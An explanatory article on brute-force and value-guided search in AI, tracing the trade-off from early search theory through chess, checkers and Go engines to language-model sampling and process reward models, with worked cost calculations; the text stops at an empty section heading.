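# Brute-force search and value-guided search in AI, and whether cheap compute makes brute force the default

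## What are brute-force search and value-guided search?

In artificial intelligence, search means trying possible answers to a problem, or possible steps towards an answer, until something works. A chess program searches when it plays out possible lines of moves before choosing a move. A language model takes part in a search when it writes a hundred attempts at a proof and a checking program picks out the valid ones. Brute-force search tries many candidates without estimating which unfinished ones are promising. Value-guided search makes that estimate, using a rule that a programmer wrote or a neural network trained on earlier attempts, and concentrates on the candidates with the highest estimates.

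Whether brute-force or value-guided search works better depends largely on the cost of computing. Value-guided search uses computation to estimate how promising unfinished work is. That computation could have gone to more attempts, and the estimate may be wrong. Without an estimate, though, most attempts are wasted. Researchers were already writing about this trade-off in the early 1960s, and the falling price of computing keeps reopening the question because it makes wasted attempts matter less.

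### A small search problem

A lock with a six-digit code has ten options for each digit, so there are 10^6 = 1,000,000 possible sequences, and one of them opens the lock. The search space is the set of all these sequences. The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step, and the depth, d, is the number of steps, so the search space holds b^d sequences.

Few real problems are as regular as a lock, but the same calculation gives their rough size. The Computer History Museum, in a history of game-playing programs, describes a robot mouse in a maze with three ways forward at every junction, so there are 3^d routes after d junctions. For chess, it gives a figure of up to 38 legal moves a turn, which produces about two million lines of play after four turns.

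Search is hard because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with depth. Each extra digit on the lock multiplies the work by ten, so a computer ten times faster can handle only one more digit in the same time. According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, anything that lowers the branching factor or shortens the path can greatly reduce the work. Reductions in branching compound at each step, so if some piece of knowledge ruled out seven of the ten options every time, only 3^6 = 729 of the million sequences would remain.

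A searcher can also gain knowledge during the search. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries settings blindly would try, on average, half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 trials. On the six-digit lock, clicks would cut the worst case from a million trials to sixty.

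The click acts as a perfect value function because it immediately and without error identifies a correct partial solution. Most problems provide only a faint signal, or one that sometimes marks a wrong partial solution as correct.

### Where knowledge can enter a search

Three parts of a search can contain knowledge. The policy is the rule or model that proposes what to try next. The value function estimates how likely an unfinished candidate is to lead to success. The verifier tests whether a finished candidate is correct.

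A search can work without a value function, but it still needs a policy to generate candidates and a test to check them. Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines a problem by a generator of possible solutions and a test that a solution must pass. For the equation AX + B = CX + D, a crude generator could produce numbers for the test to substitute into the equation. A better generator makes only changes that preserve the solution, and picks those that bring the equation closer to the form "X = something". It subtracts CX, subtracts B, and divides by A − C, solving the equation without a wrong step. Both generators use the same test, but a good enough policy leaves almost nothing to search for.

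A language model is itself the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment given the text so far, and a program draws from those probabilities, so the texts it could write form an enormous tree. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen et al., 2026) classifies ways of using extra computation by where in this tree the system chooses between options. A system can complete many answers and choose among them at the end, or it can score unfinished answers and decide which to continue. A value function is useful only for the second method.

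The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the value of a partial line of reasoning as its likelihood of reaching a correct solution. Many systems train a separate network to estimate this likelihood, and researchers call a network that scores individual steps a process reward model. Other systems have the language model grade its own partial work, which avoids the need to train a second model.

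The verifier may be very simple, checking only whether the lock opens or whether a computer program passes its tests. Mathematicians can use Lean, a formal language and program that checks proofs mechanically. Hariri and colleagues distinguish such checks from learned evaluators, which are only proxies for correctness. The same network can act as a value function or as a substitute verifier, depending on whether it scores a partial proof or a complete one.

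### How the main methods run

Exhaustive enumeration goes through every candidate in a fixed order and checks each with the verifier. It has no value function, and its policy weights all options equally. Breadth-first search tries all one-step beginnings before any two-step ones. Depth-first search follows one path to the end, then returns to the last branching point with an untried option.

Repeated sampling draws many independent attempts from the same policy, runs each to its end, and keeps those that pass the verifier. The policy alone determines what to try. Without a verifier, the program can choose the most common answer or use best-of-N, which selects the answer that a learned evaluator scores highest.

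Best-first search keeps a list of unfinished candidates and always extends the one that the value function rates highest. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes a version for language models in which the model proposes several next steps from the top-rated partial solution, a process reward model scores them, and the cycle repeats until a complete solution appears. Beam search extends every candidate in a small group by one step, scores all the results and keeps the best few. On the six-digit lock, a beam of three would score ten partial codes at the first step and thirty at each of the other five, 160 in all. But if the correct beginning ever drops out of the top three, the search cannot recover it.

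Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree in rounds. Each round selects a path down from the root, favouring branches that did well before while still giving some effort to neglected ones. At the edge of the tree, the policy proposes new steps and plays one of them out to a finish, which is called a rollout. The program records the result at every point along the path, so the averages there improve with each round. These averages serve as the value function. For Wei and colleagues, the method's attraction is that the values come from sampling, so nobody has to design an estimate by hand. However, the averages can guide the search only when rollout scores vary. On a lock without clicks, every rollout scores zero until one opens the lock, and until then the tree gives no better guidance than chance.

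### Two senses of "brute force"

In the older sense, brute force is systematic enumeration. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Brute-Force* page defines it as exhaustive search over all possible candidates. This definition excludes even backtracking, where a program discards a partial candidate as soon as it finds that no completion can work. Temple University's course notes, *Searching State Space*, use the term more loosely. They class both breadth-first and depth-first search as "blind, brute-force" because these methods use only the structure of the graph. In both senses, the program has no information about which candidates are likely to be right.

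People now also speak of brute force when a trained model makes thousands of attempts and a verifier rejects the failures. No value function guides these attempts, but training before the search can make them far better than random guesses. Suppose a problem has six steps with ten options each, like the lock, but its right answers follow some pattern, and a model has learned to pick the right option 52% of the time at every step. The model gets all six steps right in 0.52^6, or about 2%, of its attempts, while random choice gets them right once in a million. The model is about 20,000 times more likely to succeed on each attempt, even though neither method estimates how promising a partial answer is.

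If an enumeration runs through a finite space without success, the space holds no solution, whereas ten thousand failed samples show only that this model rarely or never finds one. Hariri and colleagues note that the usual ways of sampling text from a model may truncate its probabilities. Continuations below the cutoff then never appear, which can make a solution impossible to find by sampling.

Recent reasoning models make the distinction between brute-force and value-guided search even less clear. Within a single attempt, a model may write out an approach, drop it and begin another, which involves some evaluation of unfinished work. The attempt still counts as one sample from a policy with no value function, but "no value function" describes the program around the model better than the model itself.

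### What repeated attempts cost

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and c the cost of an attempt. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which is the quantity pass@k for a single problem. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and its expected cost is therefore c/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this ratio to compare language models by what a correct answer costs. When p is zero the ratio is infinite, and no number of attempts will help.

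Suppose an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time. The expected cost of a success is $5 / 0.02 = $250, or fifty attempts. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is only 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Half of all runs succeed within 35 attempts, but a few need more than 200, which raises the average. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) calculates that a 95% chance of success requires 149 attempts. That takes a budget of $745, although a buyer who stops at the first success will spend about $238 on average.

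A weaker system can be cheaper overall if each attempt costs little enough. In the same paper's comparison, a system with a 10% success rate needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, about a fifth as many as the system with a 2% success rate. But if the weaker system costs a tenth as much per attempt, its total cost is about half that of the stronger one.

All this assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same for each one. Separate draws from one model on one fixed prompt nearly meet those conditions. The usual error is to measure an average success rate over many problems and then apply it to each of them. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a simple case. Half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If every task had p = 0.5, two attempts would complete 75% of them. With the mixture they complete 59%, because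 90% of the tasks that fail the first attempt are hard ones. Allowing the second attempt raises the cost per completed task from 2c to about 2.5c, whereas the formula would keep it at 2c.

Huang then examined recorded runs of OpenHands, a program that lets a language model edit code, on 500 software-repair tasks. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks. With that average, the formula predicts 97% after four attempts, but the actual figure was 70.0%. The cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and the tasks completed only on the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

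For a single problem with p = 2%, the chance of still having no solution halves with about every 35 further attempts. Over a collection of problems, the unsolved share can fall much more slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of very hard problems follows a power law near p = 0, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) for large k, where a smaller α means more problems are crowded near zero. With α = 1/2, each halving of the unsolved share requires quadrupling the number of attempts.

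### Early statements of the problem

The first generation of AI researchers knew how quickly b^d grows. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) observed that any problem with a reliable way to check answers is in one sense trivial, because trying every possibility will eventually find a solution if one exists. By his figures, searching all paths through checkers would involve some 10^40 move choices, and chess 10^120. Even a parallel computer built from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess this way, so better hardware alone could not solve the problem. He argued that prior knowledge and results obtained during the search must guide which possibilities are tried.

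Minsky also explained why such guidance often fails. Comparing two attempts shortens a search only if the program can also identify untried attempts that resemble the better one. On hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the scores form wide plateaus that give the search no direction. He called this the mesa phenomenon. The lock without clicks is the extreme case, because all 999,999 wrong codes fail equally.

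A decade later, the applied mathematician James Lighthill used the same arithmetic to argue against the field. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's opinion of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) identified the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine the elements of a problem, as a general cause of AI's disappointments. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth quickly cancelled any advantage from more computer power. The programs that did work relied on heuristics, by which he meant stored human knowledge about the type of problem, and he considered that dependence a serious setback to the more extreme hopes for AI.

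John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic usually means any device for reducing it. His broader definition has held up better. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, reduces the explosion using averages from its own rollouts, which no human expert has to supply. But Lighthill was right about unguided search, which still grows exponentially on faster machines.

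Newell and Simon drew a more hopeful lesson from the same two decades of work. They proposed, in their heuristic search hypothesis, that a symbol-processing system, human or computer, solves problems by generating candidate structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. Because the system has limited resources, its intelligence lies in choosing well what to do next. This requires some order in the search space, because if solutions were scattered at random, one system could outperform another only by luck.

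The amount of search is therefore not a measure of intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters, according to Newell and Simon, seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon saw two remedies for the exponential growth of the search tree. The first is a selective generator, which corresponds to a policy and lowers the branching factor. This usually only postpones the exponential growth, so the system also needs information about which branch to extend, which corresponds to a value function.

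Sometimes a change of search space removes the need for search entirely. One example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying all the arrangements would take what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience". But the missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Newell and Simon conceded that this may only move the search into a space of possible ways to represent the problem, which they knew very little about.

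They generalised the hypothesis from experience, and admitted that few programs yet solved problems at a professional level. The same experience led them to warn against relying on fast computers to make up for a generator that uses little knowledge of the problem. They accepted that brute force could in theory produce good chess, but said that modest results from searching large trees had made it look much less promising than it once had. In 1949, Claude Shannon had also preferred programs that examine only the important lines to those that examine every line to a fixed depth.

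## Which kind of search won in chess, checkers and Go?

Board games have the longest record of direct competition between brute-force and value-guided search, and it begins with Shannon's analysis of chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities. Forty moves by each side then give (10^3)^40 = 10^120 variations, the figure Minsky also gave. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

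### Shannon's two strategies

A practical chess program has to stop searching well before the end of the game and estimate which side has the better position. Shannon sketched a formula that counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracts the opponent's total, worked out the same way.

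He then described two ways to use such a formula. A Type A program follows every possible line to a fixed depth, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards using minimax, which assumes that each side chooses its best move. A Type B program follows only selected lines, and continues each one until the position is quiet enough to score reliably.

Chess programmers came to call Type A "brute force", even though it includes an evaluation function. The name makes sense because the evaluation doesn't affect which positions a Type A program searches. The program reaches all of them, and it scores a position only after reaching it.

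Shannon expected Type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position. The fixed depth also causes misjudgements. If the search stops just after White captures a queen, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, even if Black will recapture on the next move. Human masters considered far fewer positions. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud, and in the example Shannon reproduced, the player considered 16 variations and 44 positions.

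Type B needs two extra rules. One detects whether a position is stable, for instance by checking that no piece is under attack by a less valuable piece. The other rates whether a move is worth exploring, with high ratings for checks, captures and attacks, and it becomes stricter further down each line. Shannon saw that this screening could reject some of the strongest moves in chess because they look bad at first, such as sacrifices, which give up a piece for an advantage that appears only several moves later.

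Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM built the first complete chess program, a Type B program, in 1957. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *The Bernstein Chess Program*, it picked the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. It therefore searched at most 7^4 = 2,401 lines, compared with 30^4 = 810,000 for a search of every move if each position has 30. Even so, it took about eight minutes a move on an IBM 704, one of the last vacuum-tube computers.

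The limit of seven was a weakness because if the best reply ranked eighth, the program would never examine it, however fast the computer. Later designers varied the limit with depth. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* lists the limits for Mac Hack, a 1960s program, as 15 moves at each of the first two plies, then 9, 9 and 7. A higher limit makes a program less likely to discard a good move, but it also brings back much of the exponential growth that the limit was meant to prevent.

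### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can skip most of the tree without risking missing a good move. In a small example from Shannon's paper, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine final positions. Black's best replies to the three moves leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. A plain minimax program scores all nine positions and chooses the move worth +1.

An alpha-beta program scores the three replies to White's first move and finds that White can be sure of +1. If the first reply it scores to the second move is −7, Black can hold White to −7 or worse, so the second move is worse than the first and the program skips the other two replies. If the −6 reply also comes up first under the third move, the program reaches the same answer by scoring five positions instead of nine.

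The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with the −7 move, then tried the −6 move and left the +1 move until last, it would have had to score all nine.

With the best possible move ordering, the number of final positions to examine falls from b^d to about b^(d/2). The program must consider all of White's alternatives, but a single good reply by Black is enough to reject each inferior one, so the tree branches fully only at about every other ply. At 30 moves per position and six plies, the count drops from 729 million final positions to about 54,000. The program can therefore search twice as deep while examining the same number of positions.

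Real programs get close to this. In his lecture slides, *Introduction*, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, gives figures for a checkers program. Minimax would visit 10^14 positions, while alpha-beta visits 310 million, or 7 million with further enhancements. The last figure is below the square root of 10^14, which is 10 million. This is possible because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and a program that stores its results can reuse them.

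The Chess Programming Wiki lists Newell and Simon, McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno among the researchers who discovered the method independently. McCarthy thought that human players also reason this way, but that the first chess programmers, including Shannon and Bernstein, had not noticed.

Bernstein's program used its estimates of how promising each move was to discard moves, so a bad estimate could lose the game. An alpha-beta program uses these estimates to decide which move to try first, so a bad one only slows the search. Full-width search could therefore benefit from chess knowledge without depending on that knowledge being right.

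### Full-width programs take over

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote Chess, the dominant chess program of the 1970s. Up to version 3.6 it was a Type B program, which searched only the moves its crude evaluation function selected. It won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, but Slate and Atkin thought it was close to collapse and had grown deeply dissatisfied with the move selector. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they rewrote the program in 1973 and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

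The new version, Chess 4.0, won that year's championship within months, with little testing. Its successors won four more North American titles and the 1977 world championship. Besides full-width search, the rewrite brought a cleaner evaluation function and a table of positions already searched, and the program ran on some of the fastest computers of the day. It lost to a selective program, Chaos, at the first world championship in 1974.

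A better comparison came in 1980, when Chaos tied for the world title with Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with special hardware for searching chess positions. Belle won the playoff convincingly. In *A Short History of Computer Chess*, Marsland (1990) called this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. He added that AI researchers had been slow to accept the idea.

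The 1983 champion, Cray Blitz, had also started as a selective program. According to Marsland, discarding moves often saved too little time to justify the risk, and a faster computer let the programmers stop discarding them while keeping most of the program's slow-to-compute chess knowledge. Faster hardware generally favoured full-width search, because extra speed lets a full-width program search deeper but does not recover a move that a selective program has discarded.

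### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, is the usual example of brute force winning. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the longer searches of the match, with a sustained peak of 330 million. The machine used 480 chips that they had designed for chess, and in three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 plies.

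In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. But Deep Blue ended up far from a pure Type A program.

The Deep Blue team wanted the search to be "highly non-uniform". An earlier machine of theirs had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than it had. Deep Blue therefore gave a line credit whenever a move was forced, meaning it scored much better than the alternatives, and searched the line more deeply once it had enough credit. In tests on a smaller version, a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some forcing lines to an estimated 40. These extensions typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies, and the team accepted that reduction. They called the full-width part "insurance" against simple errors.

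Deep Blue was partly a value-guided program, because it used the evaluation scores from one search to decide where to search further.

The evaluation function contained about 8,000 features, and the team set most of their weights by hand with advice from grandmasters. One feature concerned rooks on blocked files. A rook is more valuable on a file that no pawn blocks, but a blocked file may soon open if the blocking pawn can capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file in such cases, and Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

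Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in February 1996. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they considered its search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. Because both search and evaluation changed, we cannot tell from the rematch which mattered more. Campbell and colleagues credit several factors, including the large search capacity, the non-uniform search and the complex evaluation.

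### Checkers: from Chinook to a proof

Chinook, a checkers program that Schaeffer's group at Alberta began in 1989, was the first program to play for a human world title. In August 1992 it played Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley won four games to two, and the other games were drawn.

Chinook typically searched about 20 plies ahead, and the sponsor's eight-processor computer had recently added up to two more. It also had endgame databases, which stored the correct result for billions of positions with few pieces left. In the first game, Chinook was in trouble until its search found a line leading to a drawn position in the last database the team had computed.

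One of Chinook's losses shows how hard it can be to say whether a program needs more search or more knowledge. In *Man Versus Machine*, Schaeffer identifies a losing move in the fifth game that the program would have avoided with a few more minutes of search. He says Chinook would have drawn on a computer twice as fast, but then dismisses the point as silly because enough extra search would correct any mistake. The game also exposed a gap in Chinook's knowledge, as it underestimated the danger to "loose men", pieces that an enemy king can attack from behind. Two games later, the same gap gave Tinsley a winning position, although he missed the win.

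In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded from the match that searching deeper eventually stops being worth the extra computation, and that checkers was already close to that point. They warned that programmers would have to deal with the problems of deep brute-force search before computers could dominate either checkers or chess. They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. *CHINOOK* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) reports that better hardware let Chinook search at least two plies deeper in the 1994 rematch, but illness forced Tinsley to withdraw before either side had won a game.

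They argued that each extra ply adds less to a program's strength. Search can still eventually solve the whole game despite these diminishing returns, as it did for checkers in 2007. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to store a result for each one. Searching forward from the start was also impractical, because even a perfect alpha-beta search would have had to examine about 10^21 positions on optimistic assumptions. The team combined the two approaches. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until each line that mattered reached a position in this database.

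The backward search was exhaustive, while the forward search relied heavily on estimates. Chinook's evaluation function helped choose which positions to work on next. The program that managed the proof first treated any sufficiently good score as a win and any sufficiently bad one as a loss, which gave it the outline of a proof. It then raised the threshold step by step until only proven results remained, so a wrong estimate could waste time but not invalidate the final proof.

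The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in every five million in checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues present the result as evidence for search with little game-specific knowledge. The proof did use little knowledge of checkers, but it was feasible because the search left out almost all of the search space.

Cheaper computing also mattered. The checkers databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but in 2001 the team could do the same work in a month. Chess is a much larger problem, with about the square of the number of positions in checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time.

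### Why Go was different

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search of a billion positions would reach a depth of only seven or eight plies in Go, compared with about twelve in chess.

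The lack of a good evaluation function was a bigger obstacle. Full-width search needs a way to score the positions where it stops. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but all stones in Go are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Marsland's history appeared in a 1990 book whose editors expected Go to resist the methods that worked for chess and to need a more knowledge-based approach.

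They were right about the chess methods, but the knowledge that eventually worked did not come from rules written by experts. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, which used rollouts instead of a hand-made evaluation, raised Go programs to strong amateur level, though professionals still beat them comfortably.

AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, added two neural networks to tree search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions, and improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, using games the improved policy had played against itself.

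During a game, AlphaGo's tree search used both networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, and the search favored moves with higher probabilities. When the search reached a new position, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick rollout. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

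### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games. It began with random play and used the games it played against itself to train a single network that produced both move probabilities and a value. It dropped rollouts and scored new positions with the network alone.

In each trial, the search chose the move with the highest value of

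Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of earlier trials of the move, P is the probability that the policy gave it, N is the number of trials that have reached the position, n is the number of those trials that used this move, and c sets the weight given to exploration. After 100 trials, an untried move has a bonus of 3c if its probability is 30%, but only 0.1c if its probability is 1%. The bonus for an untried move keeps growing as N rises, so a low probability only delays a move, whereas Bernstein's limit of seven moves excluded the rest permanently.

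*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then the leading chess engine. Stockfish used alpha-beta search with an evaluation function that its developers had written and tuned by hand. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

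AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions, but it used more than a thousandth of the computation. Each position required a pass through a large neural network, and AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores. DeepMind also used 5,000 such chips to generate the practice games for training. The match shows that a learned evaluation can greatly reduce the number of positions a program needs to search. Whether it also saves computation depends on how much computation each evaluation takes and how training is counted, which researchers have since measured more carefully in smaller games.

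### Stockfish adopts a neural network

Stockfish's developers responded by combining the two designs. In August 2020 they added a small neural network to the program's evaluation, using a technique Yu Nasu invented for shogi. A chess move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. This made the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions per second on ordinary processors.

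The network was slower than the hand-written formula, so Stockfish examined fewer positions, but it played much better. The developers reported that the new version, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. They kept the hand-written formula for some positions until 2024, when they removed it in Stockfish 16.1.

Stockfish's search still descends from Type A, with a good deal of Type B added. It orders moves from most to least promising and searches the later ones less deeply. If one of those scores better than expected, Stockfish searches it again at greater depth. It also abandons some moves that look hopeless. The Chess Programming Wiki describes most current programs as closer to Type A but with some of Type B's selectivity.

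In 2026 the strongest chess engines all combine search with a learned value function, but differ in how much computation they use to evaluate each position. Stockfish runs a small network on a very large number of positions. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's design, runs a large network on far fewer. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship in 2019, but Stockfish has dominated since it adopted its own network.

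### Playing without search

With a good enough network, a program might not need to search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network rated each legal move once and chose the one with the highest rating.

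The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. It did no search during a game, but its training examples came from Stockfish's searches, so much of the search had in effect moved into preparing the training data.

Search still adds a great deal to a strong network. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 with its tree search and 3,055 when it used the network alone and played the move the network gave the highest probability. A 200-point gap on this scale means the stronger player wins about three games in four, so with a gap of more than 2,000 points, the version without search would almost never win.

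### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps in the short run, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an approach that makes better use of growing computing power. His first two examples are chess and Go.

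In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names two methods that keep improving as computation grows, search and learning, although people often cite the essay as an argument for brute force. AlphaZero learned the policy and value function that let it examine so few positions. Sutton objects to knowledge that people put in by hand, not to guiding the search.

On this reading, the lesson fits Stockfish much better than Deep Blue. Deep Blue's team spent most of the year before the second match improving a hand-made evaluation. Stockfish's developers refined their evaluation function for more than a decade, then replaced it with a network that learned from data. But Stockfish, the best engine, still uses alpha-beta search and many hand-designed rules for deciding how deeply to search each move.

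The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successes of learning still depend on human ingenuity, only in a different place. His main example was image recognition. People used their understanding of the problem to design the networks that transformed the field, giving them a structure that recognises an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the training data. Brooks added that computing is expensive and that hardware was no longer improving at its old pace, so any comparison of methods should count the total cost.

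Brooks's point also applies to games. AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules, a network suited to a board and a search method suited to two players taking turns. But these are much more general than 8,000 chess features, and the same design worked in three games. His objection is therefore stronger against the claim that human knowledge is unnecessary than against the narrower claim that people should design learning methods and leave the game-specific judgements to the program.

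Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, argues that chess programs owe much of their ability to looking ahead. Strong human players, she says, search very little because they recognise the kind of position they face. In her view, the better players are at abstraction, the less they need to search.

The chess master de Groot studied considered 44 positions in his whole analysis. Programs have also moved towards searching fewer positions, from Deep Blue's 126 million per second to AlphaZero's 60,000. Even so, AlphaZero examined more than a thousand times as many positions every second as the master did in total. It also played better than any human, so its extra search may reflect a higher standard of play as well as weaker abstraction.

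## When is a value function worth its cost?

AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but used far more computation to evaluate each one. A simple model shows when this tradeoff is worthwhile.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a problem has d steps with b options at each, and only one sequence is right. At every step a value function scores the options and keeps the best m, and the right option is among them with probability q. One pass through the reduced tree produces m^d finished candidates. The pass succeeds with probability q^d, because the value function has to keep the right option d times in a row. If the search can start again after a failure with fresh chances, it needs 1/q^d passes on average. The expected number of candidates to check is therefore

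m^d × 1/q^d = (m/q)^d

compared with up to b^d for exhaustive search.

If b = 10, m = 2, q = 0.9 and d = 10, each pass checks 1,024 candidates and succeeds 35% of the time, so the search checks about 2,900 candidates on average. Exhaustive search may have to check ten billion.

The value function reduces the number of checks whenever q is greater than m/b, the chance that m options picked at random include the right one. Here that threshold is 0.2. At q = 0.2 the value function is no better than chance, and the search again needs ten billion checks. But it doesn't have to be much better than chance, because the gain compounds at every step. At q = 0.5 the search discards the right option half the time, yet it needs only about a million checks.

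The comparison so far has ignored the compute that evaluations use. In the example with q = 0.9, each pass scores ten options at each of 1,023 branching points, which comes to about 29,000 evaluations over the expected number of passes. Guided search still uses less compute than exhaustive search unless one evaluation takes more than about 340,000 times as much compute as one check. With three steps, exhaustive search has only 1,000 candidates to check, and the threshold falls to about ten times. A slow and fairly inaccurate value function can therefore save compute in a deep search but waste it in a shallow one.

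Exhaustive search is also too weak a baseline for judging a value function when a trained policy is available. A model that picks the right option 52% of the time at every step would solve the ten-step problem in about 690 attempts on average, fewer than the 2,900 candidates in the guided search. A value function is worth adding to such a model only if it improves on sampling from the model alone.

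### Mistakes that restarts cannot fix

The formula assumes that every restart gives the value function a new chance to keep the right option. But a trained value function usually gives the same partial solution the same score every time. Suppose q = 0.9 is only an average, and the value function is always right on 90% of steps and always wrong on the other 10%. The search then solves about 35% of ten-step problems on the first pass. Restarting never solves the rest, though exhaustive search eventually would.

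*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured how often a value function discards every workable option. Language models wrote 64 partial solutions to a maths problem at each step, and a value function kept eight. The researchers completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the problems the search failed to solve, there was a step where it produced workable partial solutions but kept none of them.

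Generating more candidates helped little. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of candidate opening steps to 256, more problems had a workable one, but how often the value function kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell.

One way to guard against blind spots in a value function is never to exclude an option permanently, as with AlphaZero's exploration bonus. A cruder way is to alternate between guided and exhaustive search, giving each half the computation. The combination takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would alone, and a blind spot can't stop it from finishing. This is useful only if the exhaustive search could finish in a reasonable time.

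### Pattern databases for Rubik's Cube

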